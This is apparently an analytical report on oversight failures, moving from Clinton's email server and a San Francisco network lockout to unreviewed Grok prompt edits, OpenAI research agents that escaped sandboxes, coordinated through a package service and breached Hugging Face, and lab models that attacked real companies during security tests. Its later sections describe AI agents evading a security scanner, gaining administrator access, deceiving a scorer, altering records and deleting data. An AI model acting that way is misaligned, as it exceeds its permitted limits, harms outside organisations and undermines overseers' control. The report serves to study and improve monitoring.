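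Later reviews questioned how complete the investigation was. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found in 2018 that the FBI had considered asking to examine highly classified material that might have been relevant, but never did so. In a May 2016 draft of the request, investigators called this review necessary to complete their work, according to an Inspector General finding quoted in a memorandum from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley (2019). Richardson (2025), in *Clinton Email Investigation Omitted One Crucial Piece of Evidence, Declassified Report Finds*, identifies the material as a set of thumb drives, citing an appendix that Grassley released in July 2025. The omission weakens any claim that the FBI's investigation was exhaustive, but it isn't evidence of a breach.

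### What a second administrator would have changed

If San Francisco had given a second engineer working access, the department could have reassigned Childs on 9 July and changed the passwords the same day, avoiding the lockout. Soon after the recovery, it gave several engineers access and put the backup configurations back on a shared server.

But giving two people the same powers is a weak safeguard, because an administrator with full control can usually remove another. Ybanez had been the second administrator until the passwords changed. The city also needed a tested means of recovery, held by someone who did not run the network. When Childs took extended time off, he left Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to prove that he had not used them, so he never found out whether they were correct. A colleague's password alone would also not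 have exposed the unrecorded ways into the network that Childs had set up. To find those, someone had to review his changes and compare the equipment in the building with the inventory.

Clinton's server had a second administrator from March 2009, which helped keep it running. When Pagliano wanted another job in early 2013, the Clintons' staff could look for a company to take over, and the email service continued through the move. The earlier period, when Cooper ran the Apple server alone, is much harder to reconstruct. Cooper told the FBI he believed Clinton had an account on that server, but Pagliano said he was unaware of one when he transferred the accounts. The FBI could not check because someone had since discarded the hard drive.

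Having a second administrator did not make Clinton's server any more visible to the State Department's security office. Pagliano and Cooper were both helping the Clintons, and neither had a duty to review the other's work for the Department. To oversee the server, the Department needed to have it on its inventory and have someone outside the Secretary's circle receive its alerts. If its security staff had known about the server, they would more probably have refused to allow it and moved her to an approved system. San Francisco's managers, by contrast, knew exactly which network they had and who ran it, but they lacked access, and telling them more about the network would not have provided it.

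Even a professional firm with several staff can leave one person free to act alone, as happened after Clinton left office. In December 2014 her former chief of staff, Cheryl Mills, asked an administrator at the new provider, Platte River Networks, to stop keeping Clinton's emails for more than 60 days. He did not make the change. On 3 March 2015 a congressional committee asked Clinton's lawyers to preserve her emails, and Mills told the company about the request. In the last week of March the administrator realised he had not made the change and deleted the email archive. He first told the FBI that he did not recall deleting it, but later said that he had deleted it and had known about the preservation request. Mills and Clinton both said they were unaware of the deletions. A rule requiring a second person to approve any permanent deletion would have given someone else at the company the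 chance to stop him.

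## Unreviewed changes to xAI's Grok chatbot

In February and May 2025, xAI said that unapproved changes had caused its chatbot, Grok, to give politically slanted answers. By its account, someone had altered Grok's instructions each time without a second person's review, which briefly made Grok a single-operator system. Grok was a public product rather than an internal deployment, and members of the public exposed both changes.

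### How a system prompt works

A language model produces an answer by continuing the text it receives. When a user types a question, the company's software puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the question and sends both to the model. The system prompt can set the chatbot's tone, specify which sources it should use or list subjects it should refuse to discuss. The user normally does not see the system prompt.

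Because the software adds the same text to every conversation, an edit to the prompt can affect everyone who uses the chatbot from their next message. One person with the right access can edit a prompt in a minute, while retraining a model takes a lot of computing time and usually a team. A company may keep separate prompts for different products, and a change to one need not affect the others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, lists separate xAI prompts for Grok's chat service and for the Grok account that answers questions on X, Elon Musk's social network.

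The effects of editing a chatbot's prompt are hard to predict. A language model processes the whole prompt with every question, so an instruction about South Africa can affect answers on other subjects, whereas a rule in an ordinary program would run only when its condition was met. A few lines can also change a chatbot's whole manner. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed a short set of instructions, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to KEYT.

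### The February instruction to ignore critical sources

In early 2025, Grok was naming Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Donald Trump among the leading spreaders of misinformation on X. An X user known as Wyatt Walls then posted screenshots of Grok's system prompt, which VentureBeat reported now included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

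Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. In posts quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that an employee had added it because they thought it would help, and had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

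On 23 February, The Decoder (2025) published both the users' complaints and Babuschkin's confirmation of the reversal, so xAI seems to have acted quickly once the complaints spread. None of these reports gives the time the employee added the line, so it may have gone undetected for hours or for days.

Babuschkin blamed one new employee's judgement, but organisations review changes because both new and experienced staff misjudge things. His account does not mention the employee having to bypass any control, so apparently the employee could make the change without asking anyone.

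The change came out because users could get at Grok's prompt, so Walls had the instruction itself. This matters for less public systems, because a chatbot that leaves out certain sources still gives a normal-looking answer, and a reader who doesn't know what is missing has little reason to complain. Babuschkin said xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. The Decoder noted that the prompt also included an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin said was a precaution against the text appearing in answers by accident.

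### The May change and "white genocide"

The May change was much easier to see. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced in full, xAI said someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic that xAI did not name.

Grok soon began answering unrelated questions with passages about "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers in South Africa. The country's government says there is no evidence of persecution, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the questions included how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, what a baseball player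 had earned, and what happened in a wrestling match. When users objected, Grok would apologise and then bring up South Africa again. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, counted dozens of affected posts.

Grok's replies on X are public. When a user tags the account in a post, the bot usually answers in another post of under 450 characters, according to PolitiFact. Anyone could therefore scroll through its replies to other users and see the same subject recurring. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, did this and shared screenshots. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits him with documenting the behaviour first. CNBC (2025) then got the same kind of answer from several of its own accounts, which made faked screenshots or manipulation by one user unlikely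 explanations.

CNBC reported that users had noticed the strange answers on Wednesday afternoon, which began on the US east coast five hours and 45 minutes after the change. By Thursday morning Grok's answers were different. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says the behaviour lasted several hours on Wednesday. xAI's statement gave the time of the change but not when it was reversed or when xAI's staff first noticed the problem, so nobody outside the company can tell whether staff noticed before the public did.

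In its statement, released late on Thursday, xAI said that it already had a code review process for prompt changes and that someone had "circumvented" it. The company did not publish the altered text, explain how the change got past review or say what happened to whoever made it. An early Associated Press report, carried by Cheddar, noted that xAI had not said who was responsible, while a later version in Newsday (2025) attributed the change to an employee. That attribution is reasonable because xAI promised to stop its employees from making such changes, but it does not establish whether the person was junior or senior.

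Many users suspected Musk, who was born in South Africa and has promoted similar claims, but no public evidence shows that he ordered or made the change. Grok's own answers are weak evidence. PinkNews' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025) reported that on Wednesday Grok told users its creators had instructed it to address the topic. By Thursday, it was denying to CNBC that it had been programmed to promote harmful ideas. A chatbot can repeat its instructions correctly or invent them, and only a saved copy of the prompt would show which Grok had done.

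The change may also have affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews killed. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" could have influenced answers on this subject too, though its evidence for that instruction is a prompt recited by Grok. Members of Congress who wrote to xAI in July cited a company statement that linked the reply to an unauthorised modification. Users who asked about baseball could see at once that something was wrong, but this problem was harder to notice because it appeared only when somebody asked about the Holocaust.

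### What xAI promised, and what it did

xAI announced three remedies with its May statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and deal with problems that automated systems missed.

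The next failure came less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to Grok's code changed the behaviour of its account on X, according to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok praised Hitler and, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported, took the name of a video game villain. This time xAI blamed outdated code rather than an employee acting alone. It said the change was active for 16 hours. It suspended the account's replies on the evening of 8 July.

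If the monitoring team was in place by then, it was far too slow. Some of those hours fell overnight in the United States, when fewer people there were using the bot, but a round-the-clock team is meant to cover nights too.

The July failure also exposed a gap in the prompts xAI had published on GitHub. The programmer Simon Willison compared xAI's explanation with the GitHub record and reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending the politically correct appeared nowhere in the published history. Grok had therefore been running on text that the public had never had a chance to review. Willison thought this happened because xAI updated the page by hand, and he urged the company to publish every new prompt there automatically.

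Publication worked for a time. That same month, Willison (2025) could follow individual corrections to Grok's prompts, including one that added just three words. But as of 10 September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed no update to the prompts since 18 November 2025. The Future of Life Institute gives the last update as December 2025. Meanwhile, xAI had released new versions of Grok and kept updating other projects on the same page. The prompts are unlikely to have stayed the same across several new models, so the promise to publish every change has most probably lapsed. Even so, the Institute found that only xAI and Anthropic, of the nine companies it graded, published system prompts at all.

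Much less is known about the review requirement. In July 2025 the lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had introduced after May (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI has not published technical evidence that would answer them, such as a description of what now stops an employee acting alone from editing the prompt. No later Grok incident has been publicly traced to a lone employee, which is mildly encouraging, but outsiders would only hear of one if xAI admitted it.

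The monitoring team is equally hard to assess. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* repeated in August 2026 that xAI had introduced 24-hour monitoring and extra review, but gave no evidence for either. The article was about users who had tricked Grok into posting threats against Musk. The posts disappeared quickly, so a person or program was watching, though xAI issued no formal statement. In March 2026 X was also investigating racist posts by Grok, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Because that investigation followed the posts' publication, it provides little evidence of how quickly anyone spotted them.

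Other evidence from 2026 gives some reason for doubt. The Greek news site Liberal.gr reported that former employees had told The Verge that xAI neglected safety, and that one had called it a dead area at the company. They were anonymous and were not describing prompt review in particular. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but xAI had not returned the institute's survey, so some of the gaps may reflect missing information rather than inaction.

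Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, is a closer parallel. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that the site had stopped reviewing edits without announcing it. Grokipedia is a different product from Grok and has a different review process, but the same company runs it, and the public learned from outside researchers that reviews had stopped.

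### The same change in a model used only by staff

If someone had made the May change to an assistant that only employees could use, people asking for help with code would have received paragraphs about South Africa, and some would have noticed on the first morning. Unlike the public, they could also have looked up who maintained the assistant and perhaps read its prompt.

It is less certain that they would have reported it. Each employee would have seen only their own conversation, with no public page of replies to show that everyone had the same problem. Staff at an AI company are also used to odd behaviour from unfinished models, and could easily have taken this for a colleague's experiment. Unlike Toler and CNBC, they would have had a reason to keep quiet if they suspected that a senior manager had ordered the change.

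A change like February's would be much harder to catch in an internal system, and could stay in place for months. If someone changed an AI research assistant's prompt so that it left out test results that made a new model look unsafe, its summaries would read normally, and the people relying on them would not know what was missing. An agent that writes code or runs experiments may produce no conversation to read, only a large volume of work that employees check in part.

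A company therefore has to build substitutes for public scrutiny. The most direct is software that blocks a new prompt from loading until a second person has approved it. This enforces separation of duties, which people could evidently bypass under xAI's earlier process. Urgent fixes would need an exception, and each use of it should alert someone who cannot edit the prompt.

The company can also automatically compare a model's live prompt with the last approved copy every few minutes. That would catch an edit that bypassed review, and it would have flagged the July lines if nobody had approved them. Letting all staff read the current prompt and its history would give them the same chance Walls had. Some research prompts may need to stay confidential, but a reviewer outside the project could read those.

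A company can change a model's answers without changing its prompt, so checking the prompt is not enough. The Decoder reported tests from April 2025 in which Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or a filter on the answers could explain this. When asked to be more open about such methods, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

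The answers need testing as well. A program could put the same few hundred questions to an internal model every hour and flag sudden differences from its earlier answers. A question about HBO would probably have revealed the May change before most of xAI's staff were awake. The program would have missed the February change unless one of the questions concerned Musk, Trump and misinformation. People who know what an insider might want to hide therefore need to help write the questions, and the person who maintains the prompt should not be able to see them all.

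## OpenAI's internal research agents and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI reported two failures involving AI models running inside the company. In the first, a new model acted outside its limits while staff were using it under monitoring, and the company withdrew it until better safeguards were ready. In the second, agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned a week after the break-in ended that its own agents were responsible, although some employees had seen signs of trouble since late May.

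### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

In May OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post of 20 July, reports that when staff began limited, monitored use of the model, it often kept trying after it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user. Sometimes it looked for ways out of its sandbox, the isolated computer environment it was supposed to stay in.

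In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It took an hour to get past the sandbox and post its method. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

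Another time, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model deliberately evaded the scanner. It was open about this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

OpenAI's tests before internal release had missed this behaviour. Tests written for models that work for shorter periods give a model less time to find a weakness. Many controls on AI assistants approve or block one action at a time, but a model that works for days can take a series of steps that each look acceptable and lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks.

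The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen, and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that follows entire sessions and can pause them and alert the user. To check the monitor, staff replayed a small set of earlier situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Limited access had resumed several weeks before the post appeared, and the company had seen no serious evasion since.

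This is fairly good evidence for limited release, since people were watching and the company could withdraw the model. But OpenAI graded its own misses, and one of them was a failed attempt to access other employees' computing resources without a good reason. The alert described in the post goes to the person using the model, who wants the task finished and can decide that the alert was false and let the work continue. The post does not mention security staff receiving a copy, so a user who dismissed an alert about a real problem might be the only person who knew about it.

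### Why the breach involved a different model

OpenAI has not said that this model was the main one in the Hugging Face breach, and the dates suggest it was not. The two are easy to confuse because both were internal and unusually persistent, and because OpenAI published its post on the day it traced the break-in to its own agents.

OpenAI announced the geometry result about two months before 20 July, so around 20 May. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference to date the start of the "highly persistent" experimental model's training to 11 June. On that timeline, it cannot be the model that produced the geometry result. The two may share an ancestor, because developers often build new models from earlier ones.

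The link OpenAI draws concerns safeguards. In its first statement on the breach, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left off the protections for long-running models during the security test because the test was meant to probe the models' ability to attack. By the time of the breach, OpenAI had probably restored the paused model with a monitor, but a second persistent model was running elsewhere in the company without one.

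### What staff saw in May and June

OpenAI trains its research models partly by giving them many tasks and rewarding success. In most training and testing, each agent is meant to be isolated from the others, often without internet access. But in the spring of 2026, many agents could reach the same internal service, which supplied them with software packages.

OpenAI's 26 August technical report explains how this went wrong. On 12 May, an agent could not access a file it needed for its task, so it saved a note to the service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also got past their isolation and reached the internet.

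Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that OpenAI did not allow. The report does not identify the team or anyone it told. Researchers may treat odd behaviour in a training run as a flaw in the experiment, to fix before the next one. If that happened here, it would explain why nobody opened a security incident, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

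If Willison's dates are right, OpenAI began training the model that later led the attack about two weeks after the team's observation, in an environment that still had the message board and the way out to the internet. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that the model had increasingly probed parts of the system that were off limits. Some of this probing earned a reward, which taught the model to do more of it. If a warning had reached the right person in May, OpenAI could have repaired the environment before the run started.

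On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted security staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. They also found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

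OpenAI does not give its responders' reasons. The most likely one is that the activity seemed to have an authorised source, since a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking. Yahoo's security team made the opposite mistake in 2015, when it assumed that a program approved by management belonged to an intruder. OpenAI's responders identified the source correctly, but they could not tell from that whether the agents were still attacking only the test's assigned targets.

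The on-call staff also did not know that agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before the alert. No one found this out until 5 July. Stopping the test on 27 June would have cut short more than a week in which the agents controlled a service that much of the research environment relied on.

### The July outage and the restart

The agents finally drew a full response by accident, when they used the package service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day a monitoring alert went off, and responders looking into the failure found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the service offline, kept its stored data, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route to administrator rights. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker and brought a rebuilt service online. The new copy started empty, so the message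 board disappeared as a side effect.

The response was quick and fairly thorough by the standards of an ordinary break-in. It closed the security hole but did not address the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI's report, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

The responders had repaired one flaw, as they would after an attack by a single intruder. But agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were sharing what they found, so a weakness that one discovered after days of work was soon available to the others. A leader who knew this would have had reason to expect the agents to look for another way out, and to assign someone to watch for it before the tests resumed.

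The gap arose even though people at OpenAI already knew about the message board. The internal team had seen it in late May, and the responders of 27 June had also identified it. Eight days later the leaders of the response apparently still did not know of it. OpenAI has not explained where communication broke down. The June responders may have closed the matter without a written record, or recorded it somewhere the July team did not look. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so security staff could easily have dealt with the compromised server and regarded the notes between agents as a matter for researchers.

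The State Department had a similar problem with Hillary Clinton's server, where several offices each knew only part of the story. One manager there reportedly told staff not to discuss the system. Nothing published about the OpenAI case suggests that anyone gave such an instruction, so a routine handover of the June responders' findings might have been enough.

OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. It has not published who approved it or what that person knew about the May and June observations. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest agent that independent reviewers later studied started running. By that afternoon they had a new message board. Since the agents needed less than a day to replace what OpenAI had wiped, stopping the June test alone would probably not have prevented the breach. The company would also have needed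 to find out why agents kept leaving their assigned tasks, and to keep the tests off until it had an answer or a working monitor.

### The intrusion and its discovery

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 workers (units that process datasets for its live service), obtained credentials for its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other companies. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

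Hugging Face detected the attack and, on 13 July, locked the agents out. OpenAI still did not know that its agents were involved. Its staff learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of its data.

Meanwhile, agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a cluster of research machines. The response was not slow for a human team investigating an unexplained alert on a Sunday, but it left the agents a long time to act. They had needed less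 than 13 hours to get from their first commands on a Hugging Face machine to control of several clusters there.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. Its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them because its attacker had used them, and that its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the connection public the next day.

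In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which were not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Some of that later activity involved a different internal model. OpenAI found the Hugging Face breach while investigating the attacks on its own systems. If the agents had left those systems alone after 13 July, Hugging Face would probably have identified the source first, from the server name in its records.

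The detection time depends on which event counts as the start of the harm. OpenAI recognised the Hugging Face intrusion nine days after it began. The alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and 54 days after the first unintended internet access on 26 May. For nearly all of those 54 days, at least one team at the company knew part of what had happened. A faster alarm would have helped with the July intrusion, but in the earlier period OpenAI lacked a rule about whom to tell.

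### What the independent reviewers found

OpenAI invited two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

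Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever joined the board. But of those active on it as the attack grew, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the persistent research model. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. They consider stealing the test answers, the motive given in early press accounts, a minor one. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and nothing the agents did at Hugging Face could have raised their marks.

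The test's design caused some of the trouble. Its creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs could not be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents seldom gave up, and they were more likely to find the board the longer they could work.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. This omission matters because a careless prompt can cause a great deal of misbehaviour. However, that explanation is less likely given the reviewers' report that each agent was clearly instructed to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another.

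The review has limits that make its findings less certain. It covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so the authors used AI agents to do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the authors say they cannot rule out that it misled them. When early versions of their data proved incomplete, they looked for more evidence, which is reassuring about the main counts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, although the authors state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

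More importantly for oversight, the agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and almost everything before 7 July. Nobody independent has checked OpenAI's account of the events of late May, 27 June and 5 July. That account is more credible because it embarrasses the company, but an outside reviewer might have found further warnings or learned who made which decisions.

### Who was in a position to notice

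Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the main model, and only for research. That limited the risk of theft, but it also meant that few people were familiar with the model's behavior. Staff caught the paused model's failures because people were working with it and a monitor was tracking its actions. In the July tests, the model ran as many agents at once, and nobody was reading their sessions. There were tens of thousands of sessions, too many for the few people with access to follow.

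The agents did not hide from human reviewers either. They wrote about cheating and about the attack in plain language in their reasoning, where any person or program that looked could have found it. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" before going ahead. Some agents did alter records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts. As far as they could tell, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, and OpenAI reached much the same conclusion.

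OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works and flags signs of trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, states that the monitors covered most internal use of coding agents and many of the major training runs. They did not cover the evaluations involved in the breach. The technical report describes the earlier monitoring effort as focused on coding use rather than research workloads.

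Tests of hacking ability needed monitoring at least as much as office coding did, because in them capable models attempted attacks with many of the usual restraints off. Starting with coding agents was sensible in that they work on the company's real software every day, while a sandboxed test is supposed to affect nothing outside the sandbox. But that reasoning depends on the sandbox containing the agents, and the June alert had already shown agents moving beyond their assigned environment.

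The agents ran without the production safeguards: the filters that block dangerous requests, the standing instructions for public models to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a filter that blocked discussion of attacks would have ruined the measurement.

The case for switching off the other two safeguards is weaker. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case OpenAI tried. A reviewer that blocked only actions aimed outside the assigned target would have left the agents free to attack that target. It could have slowed the tests and raised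 false alarms, but it would not necessarily have spoiled the result. OpenAI appears to have switched the safeguards off together when only some of them interfered with the tests.

OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On that estimate, the alert would have come at least ten days before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

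The estimate is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI had tuned its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, using what it learned from investigating it. The version available in early July might have done worse. A page to the security team would also have helped only if somebody then stopped the run. On 27 June, security staff had an alert, found the right test and let it continue. OpenAI's later rules on when staff must pause an experiment therefore matter as much as the monitor.

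### The warnings that went to executives

OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did, since an earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the attack. The observation in late May gave OpenAI its best chance to prevent it, because the model that led the attack had probably not yet begun training.

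The observations of May and June seem not to have reached the leaders of incident response, but separate warnings reportedly went directly to senior executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report of 29 September. According to the Times, which had seen the messages, two employees emailed the executives months before the breach to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that no new security measures followed.

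Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, concludes that OpenAI should replace its management. The emails alone are not enough to support that conclusion, because executives at a large company receive many warnings and most come to nothing. But this warning was specific and described the gap that OpenAI later admitted in its monitoring, which was not running on the July tests. If the Times account is accurate, at least some executives knew of a weakness in oversight that the people answering alerts in June and July may not have known about. If the two groups had shared what they knew, the executives might have taken the emails more seriously after hearing that agents were using a message board, and the responders might have been slower to let a test continue after learning that nobody was monitoring the tests.

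NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The complaints were mostly about how easily outsiders could obtain the company's secrets, so they do not show that anyone foresaw agents breaking out. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. One of NDTV's sources said that a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August, which suggests that the company thought it was behind on security.

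### The copy found on 29 July

After 20 July OpenAI had to shut down the models involved, which required knowing where they were running. Training a model produces many checkpoints, which are versions saved at different stages. Each can run by itself. Researchers may copy one to their own project or use it as the starting point for another model, so shutting down one copy may leave others running.

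By 23 July teams had reported that every workload using the family of research models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the model files. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more checkpoint from the same family and shut it down. OpenAI describes this checkpoint as "low-traffic", so something was presumably still sending it requests. It had stayed available for six days after the reports of a complete shutdown, and for nine days after the company learned what other models in the family had done.

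In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. That may have been true of the prototype, but staff found the further checkpoint the next day, so OpenAI published the update before it had finished looking for closely related models.

There is no sign that this last checkpoint did any harm, and OpenAI has not said who was using it or whether it had access to tools. The delay in finding it came even though the whole company was supposed to be looking. In ordinary months, nobody would have been searching for a little-used checkpoint. If OpenAI had kept an inventory of each checkpoint's owner and where copies were running, staff could have searched by working down a list. OpenAI had to assemble at least part of such an inventory during the emergency, and has since moved the known checkpoints into restricted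 storage and removed the copies it could find from their original research locations.

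## Security tests at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that reached real companies

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The tests were capability evaluations of a kind the company regularly runs before releasing a model. Nobody had hidden them from management, and they did not depend on a single operator. Even so, Anthropic did not find the three break-ins until late July, although the earliest dated from April. A fourth break-in, from January, went unnoticed for at least six months.

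A contractor called Irregular built all the tests involved. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* describes it as an Israeli company with about 35 employees, founded in 2023, that tests advanced models before launch. OpenAI and Meta were also clients, and their models reached the internet from Irregular's tests too.

### What happened in the tests

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model receives a fictional scenario, often involving a made-up company, and has to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. The prompt also set no limits on where to look.

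In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs because the company's web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later report, the model also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database. The third model, an internal research model, was not meant for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

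Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, revealed the fourth case. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a session, apparently this one, ended only when the model used up its allowance of text. If so, the model had tried to stop, and no staff member was watching the run closely enough to stop it.

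All four models ran without production safeguards, though the three described in July were not helpful-only models and still had their ordinary safety training.

### Who was responsible for the network

Irregular built the test environments, and Anthropic supplied the model and told it in the prompt that there was no internet access. Anthropic blamed the open connection on a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. In its July account, Anthropic did not specify which company was supposed to block the connection or which was supposed to confirm that it was blocked.

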